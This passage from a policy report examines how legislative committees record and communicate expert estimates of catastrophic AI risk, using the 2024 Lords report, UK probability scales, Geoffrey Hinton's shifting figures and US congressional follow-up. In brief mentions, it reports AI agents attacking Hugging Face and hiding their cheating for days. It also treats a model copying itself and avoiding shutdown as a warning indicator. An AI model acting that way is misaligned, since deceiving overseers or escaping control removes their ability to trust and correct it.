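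AI developers can't yet show that a model meets such a limit, because they have no failure rates to combine. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable. The main companies' policies rely largely on what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

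Evaluators can test for such abilities before release, but Raman and colleagues consider these abilities an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend a margin of safety, so that developers stop well before the dangerous point. Whoever sets the margin has to judge how likely a model that barely meets it is to cause a disaster anyway. A committee can ask the company for that probability and the reasons behind it.

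## Writing up the evidence and carrying it into law

Most legislators who vote on a bill will read the committee's report, or just its summary, without having watched the experts being questioned. Staff therefore need to write up disputed estimates in a form that stays accurate when shortened or quoted.

### What to record

This example uses the revised answers of the invented panel of eight from the two-hour session. The reasons and interests are also invented.

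| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | The full wording of question 2, and the date the experts answered it |
| Spread | 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% (median 3.5%) |
| Changes after discussion | Two experts changed their answers, one after a misreading (40% to 15%) and one after learning a new fact (0.1% to 0.5%) |
| Reasons for low answers | Killing so many people is hard, and developers would shut down a dangerous system first |
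| Reasons for high answers | Nobody knows how to control systems that are more capable than people |
| Interests | Two experts work for AI developers, and one has campaigned for a ban |
| What would change their minds | Three would go higher if an independent evaluator found that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown |

If the committee has promised anonymity, staff shouldn't print "works for an AI developer" beside a particular answer, because in a group of eight that could identify the person. They can list the panel's interests together, as in the table, or ask the experts for permission to say more.

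The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* sets similar rules for intelligence analysts. They should name the indicators that would alter their uncertainty, where they can, and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. A committee that returns to AI risk after a year should do the same. If the median estimate has risen from 3.5% to 6%, for example, readers should be able to tell whether the same experts revised their estimates or the committee consulted different experts.

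### The Lords report of February 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) is a good example of what happens when a committee states likelihoods in words. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and focused on the next three years.

The committee concluded that catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years" but that nobody could rule them out. It defined a catastrophe using the impact scale in the government's National Risk Register, but described the threshold in three different ways.

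| Where | Threshold for a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Summary | More than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damage |
| Discussion of the evidence | More than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" more than £10 billion in damage |
| Conclusion | Thousands of UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damage |

A cyberattack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe only under the second version. When the House debated the report in November 2024, committee member Kamall (2024), in *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, stated the finding even more loosely, speaking of about 1,000 deaths and "the next few years".

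The committee cited two exchanges with witnesses and five written submissions for its judgement about the three years. Three of the submissions came from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and the other two came from the Royal Academy of Engineering and a government department. The committee had warned at the start of the same chapter that some organisations might have an interest in emphasising or playing down risk, but it did not say how it had allowed for this. The companies may well have been right, but a reader can't tell whether the conclusion would stand without their evidence.

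The committee thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within a decade. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, had told it that he saw no strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell said that these models were only a piece of the puzzle and couldn't yet make and carry out long-term plans, but that he couldn't rule out researchers fixing this within 20 years. The committee also mentioned surveys that gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. It didn't explain how it got from this evidence to "highly likely".

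The committee called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" in its summary, but acknowledged in the body of the report that experts had reached no consensus on the long-term likelihood of such a risk. Someone who read only the summary would not learn how unsettled the evidence was.

### How the Lords report reads after 2026

By December 2026, two months before the three years were up, no AI catastrophe on this scale had happened. This is little evidence of how good the forecast was, because "not likely" could fairly describe either a 1% or a 30% chance.

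The committee's description of the technology has dated more. It considered whether AI agents could move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks, and cited research suggesting that they could not yet do this. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They had also tried for days to hide their cheating, so the lack of long-term planning that Russell described is now less reassuring. These events remove some of the support for the committee's conclusions but don't contradict them, because the committee had allowed for sudden leaps in capability.

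The committee's advice has held up better. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, had told the committee that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risk. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and wanted the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to publish such indicators as an immediate priority. It also wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models and thought relying on a few companies' promises would be naive. In November 2026, the government still would not commit to giving the institute legal powers.

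### Words for probabilities

UK intelligence analysts use a scale called the Probability Yardstick to match expressions of likelihood to numbers. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the approximate ranges.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
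| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The Lords committee did not adopt this scale, although analysts were already using it, and the committee's words make little sense when read against it. The committee called it "highly likely" that no existential catastrophe would happen within a decade, which on the scale leaves a 10% to 20% chance that one would. But it also described the risk, with no time limit, as a "remote chance", which means 5% at most. A catastrophe can't be more likely within ten years than over all time. The committee probably meant "highly likely" to express more certainty than the scale gives it, but an official trained on the scale could reasonably conclude that the Lords were about as worried as Geoffrey Hinton. One peer questioned the committee's "remote chance" and cited a conversation with Hinton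 in the November 2024 debate, recorded in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

People have long misread such words. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, thought this meant a 65% chance, but a State Department official had taken it to mean a much lower one. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, they gave figures ranging from 20% to 80%.

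Even with a published scale, readers can misread likelihood words. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which also gives its likelihood words fixed meanings. People tended to read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and those who doubted climate change read them differently from those who didn't. Readers did better when every sentence gave the numerical range beside the word. A later study by Budescu's team found the same in 24 countries.

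The UK government prefers words to numbers for expressing probability because a figure like 55% can look more precise than the evidence allows. For AI risk, the bigger difficulty is that "remote chance" covers everything from one in a billion to 5%. An analyst would have to use it for all three break-even probabilities of the $100 billion law discussed earlier (0.021%, 0.21% and 2.1%). The National Risk Register's likelihood scale would have suited the Lords committee better because it has separate bands for below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, and 1% to 5%, but the committee borrowed only the Register's impact scale.

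It would help any committee to rate its confidence in each judgement as high, moderate or low, as the analysts do. They base the rating on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it and how quickly the situation is changing. An estimate of extinction risk from AI would almost certainly get a low rating. A summary could then read "a 3.5% chance (range 0.5% to 20%), low confidence", which is only slightly longer than "a remote chance".

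### How Hinton's number changed

Probability estimates also lose their meaning when people repeat them without the original question. Hinton has given an estimate of 10% to 20% for years, but not always for the same thing.

| Occasion | Event | Period | What came with the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion with METR, 2024 | An existential catastrophe | None | His own view was above 50%, and 10% to 20% allowed for people who disagreed |
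| BBC radio, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years, in news reports | Asked whether he had moved from 10%, he said "Not really" |
| CBS television, April 2025 | AI takes over | None | He called it a wild guess |
| Sanders's panel, April 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | None in the reported question | Four researchers said the warning wasn't exaggerated |
| BBC, 2026 | AI kills everyone | A decade | He found 10% not unreasonable, but said nobody knows how to estimate it |

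The qualification from 2024 matters most, but legislators seem rarely to hear it. Hinton's 10% to 20% already averages his own opinion with those of people he knows, so a committee that combines it with other experts' estimates may count some of their views twice. To get his own judgement, the committee has to ask what figure he would give if he ignored everyone else's opinion.

News reports changed the December 2024 answer within days. Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more* (2024) reported that Hinton had "upped" his prediction. This had some basis, since 10% to 20% is higher than 10%, and he said "If anything" when the interviewer suggested he was going up. But his first words were that he hadn't really changed his mind, while a reader of the report would have imagined that he had reconsidered the evidence and become more alarmed.

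The period can hide a real change as well. If a 10% to 20% risk is spread evenly over 30 years, the risk in the first ten is about 3.5% to 7%:

1 − 0.9^(1/3) ≈ 3.5%

1 − 0.8^(1/3) ≈ 7.2%

A 10% chance within a decade is worse than a 10% to 20% chance within 30 years, even though it sounds like the lower end of the same estimate. Staff who quote an outside expert should copy the event, the period and the date from the original recording, and ask the expert to confirm them.

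### From the Insight Forums to the roadmap

A summary can leave out disagreement between participants, as Schumer's published account of the eighth forum does. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) lists four points after the words "I think we can all agree". The last is that research on alignment, which means getting AI to act as people intend, is key to reducing existential risk, and that the federal government should help. Two hours earlier, several participants had put that risk at zero. They may have supported the research anyway, but readers of the statement could not tell that participants disagreed about the danger, or by how much.

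Later that day, after the ninth forum, Schumer promised that Congress would now work on "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation" (Lazzaro, 2023, *2023's most pleasant surprise*). Five months later, he and his three co-hosts, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) wrote in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the roadmap did not "propose or even contemplate" a comprehensive AI law.

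The senators were most specific about money. They wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, and they named, by number, bills that would help to spend it. On dangerous systems, they encouraged companies not to release AI that fails industry standards and asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, but they named no bill for either purpose.

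The senators asked committees to define AGI and characterise its likelihood and risks, placing the request under national security. The request was sensible, and a structured elicitation could supply something close to it. But the senators set no deadline and did not assign the work to a particular committee, and no Senate committee appears to have published such an estimate since.

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected scathing reactions from many civil-society groups. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called the forums a "stalling tactic". Damon Hewitt, a civil-rights lawyer who had attended one, compared the roadmap to a treadmill. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had found the mood at the second forum positive, was now disappointed and sad. IBM's chief executive,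 who had also attended, praised the roadmap.

Most of these critics worried about discrimination, privacy and corporate power, not extinction. The charge of stalling is hard to prove, since the hosts had always said that committees would write the bills. But the critics were right that a list of suggestions cannot replace a law. To address this, the Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) offered proposals a month later that could form the basis of legislation.

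In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved several AI bills, including two that the roadmap had named, but none became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. In May 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The roadmap had supported considering such a law, although victims and their families had campaigned for it separately. Congress came closest to an answer on AGI in the defence act of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. That gives the task to military officials, who may know a lot about rival countries' systems but have less reason to publish what they find.

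### Does testimony change laws?

Researchers struggle to determine whether expert testimony affects which laws pass, because committees often hold hearings on bills that their leaders already want to pass. A law that follows helpful testimony might have passed without it.

The sociologists Paul Burstein and Elizabeth Hirsh examined testimony on a sample of proposals in Congress and reported in 2007 that evidence about whether a policy would work was associated with its chances of becoming law. In Britain, Meghan Benton and Meg Russell studied seven House of Commons committees and found in 2013 that governments accepted about 40% of their recommendations. Governments were less likely to accept recommendations for large changes, and a ban on superintelligence would be a very large change.

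The clearest evidence that information can change policy comes from an experiment in Brazil. Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. The invited mayors' towns were about ten percentage points more likely to adopt the letters than the towns of mayors who weren't invited. But reminder letters are cheap and almost nobody lobbies against them, whereas an AI law could cost billions and legislators have no trial showing that it prevents catastrophes.

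An idea can sometimes be traced from a hearing to a bill. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that included licensing by an independent body, and in 2025 they introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme. The hearings clearly contributed to the senators' thinking, but they might have reached the same position without Altman.

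### What followed the sessions of 2026

The most promising federal bill of September 2026 seems to have been prompted more by a social media post than by testimony. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that, according to people with knowledge of the talks, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated the bill. Coxon did not testify to the New York City Council until October. His warning can't be the whole explanation, because news of the talks came out just two days after he posted it. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI was emailing congressional offices to ask for a safety law.

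The dates also rule out some tempting explanations for other measures.

| Session | What people might credit it with | What the dates show |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's briefing, 16 September | His bill to ban superintelligence | He was already planning the bill by 10 September |
| Hawley's hearing, 30 September | A federal law on rogue AI | The hearing ended without agreement on next steps |
| New York City Council hearing, 5 October | California's laws on AI verification and auditors | The governor had signed them by 10 September |

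The sessions may still have won support for bills that others had started. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the Klobuchar bill within a week, but in December the Associated Press still couldn't identify the core of a future federal law. House Democrats planned a select committee on AI with subpoena power, which would at least make it harder for executives to stay away. LaCasse noted that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might resist giving up some of their jurisdiction.

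Committees could make their influence much easier to trace. Staff who draft a bill can attach a note to each clause, naming the evidence behind it. For instance, a note in an Australian bill requiring companies to report break-ins could cite Jason Kwon's admission in Sydney that the government might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

The same note can list what the experts said would change their minds. For example, three of them might say they would raise their estimates if an AI model copied itself outside its developer's control. The bill can then require companies to report any such event to the committee within days, so that the committee knows when to ask the experts again.
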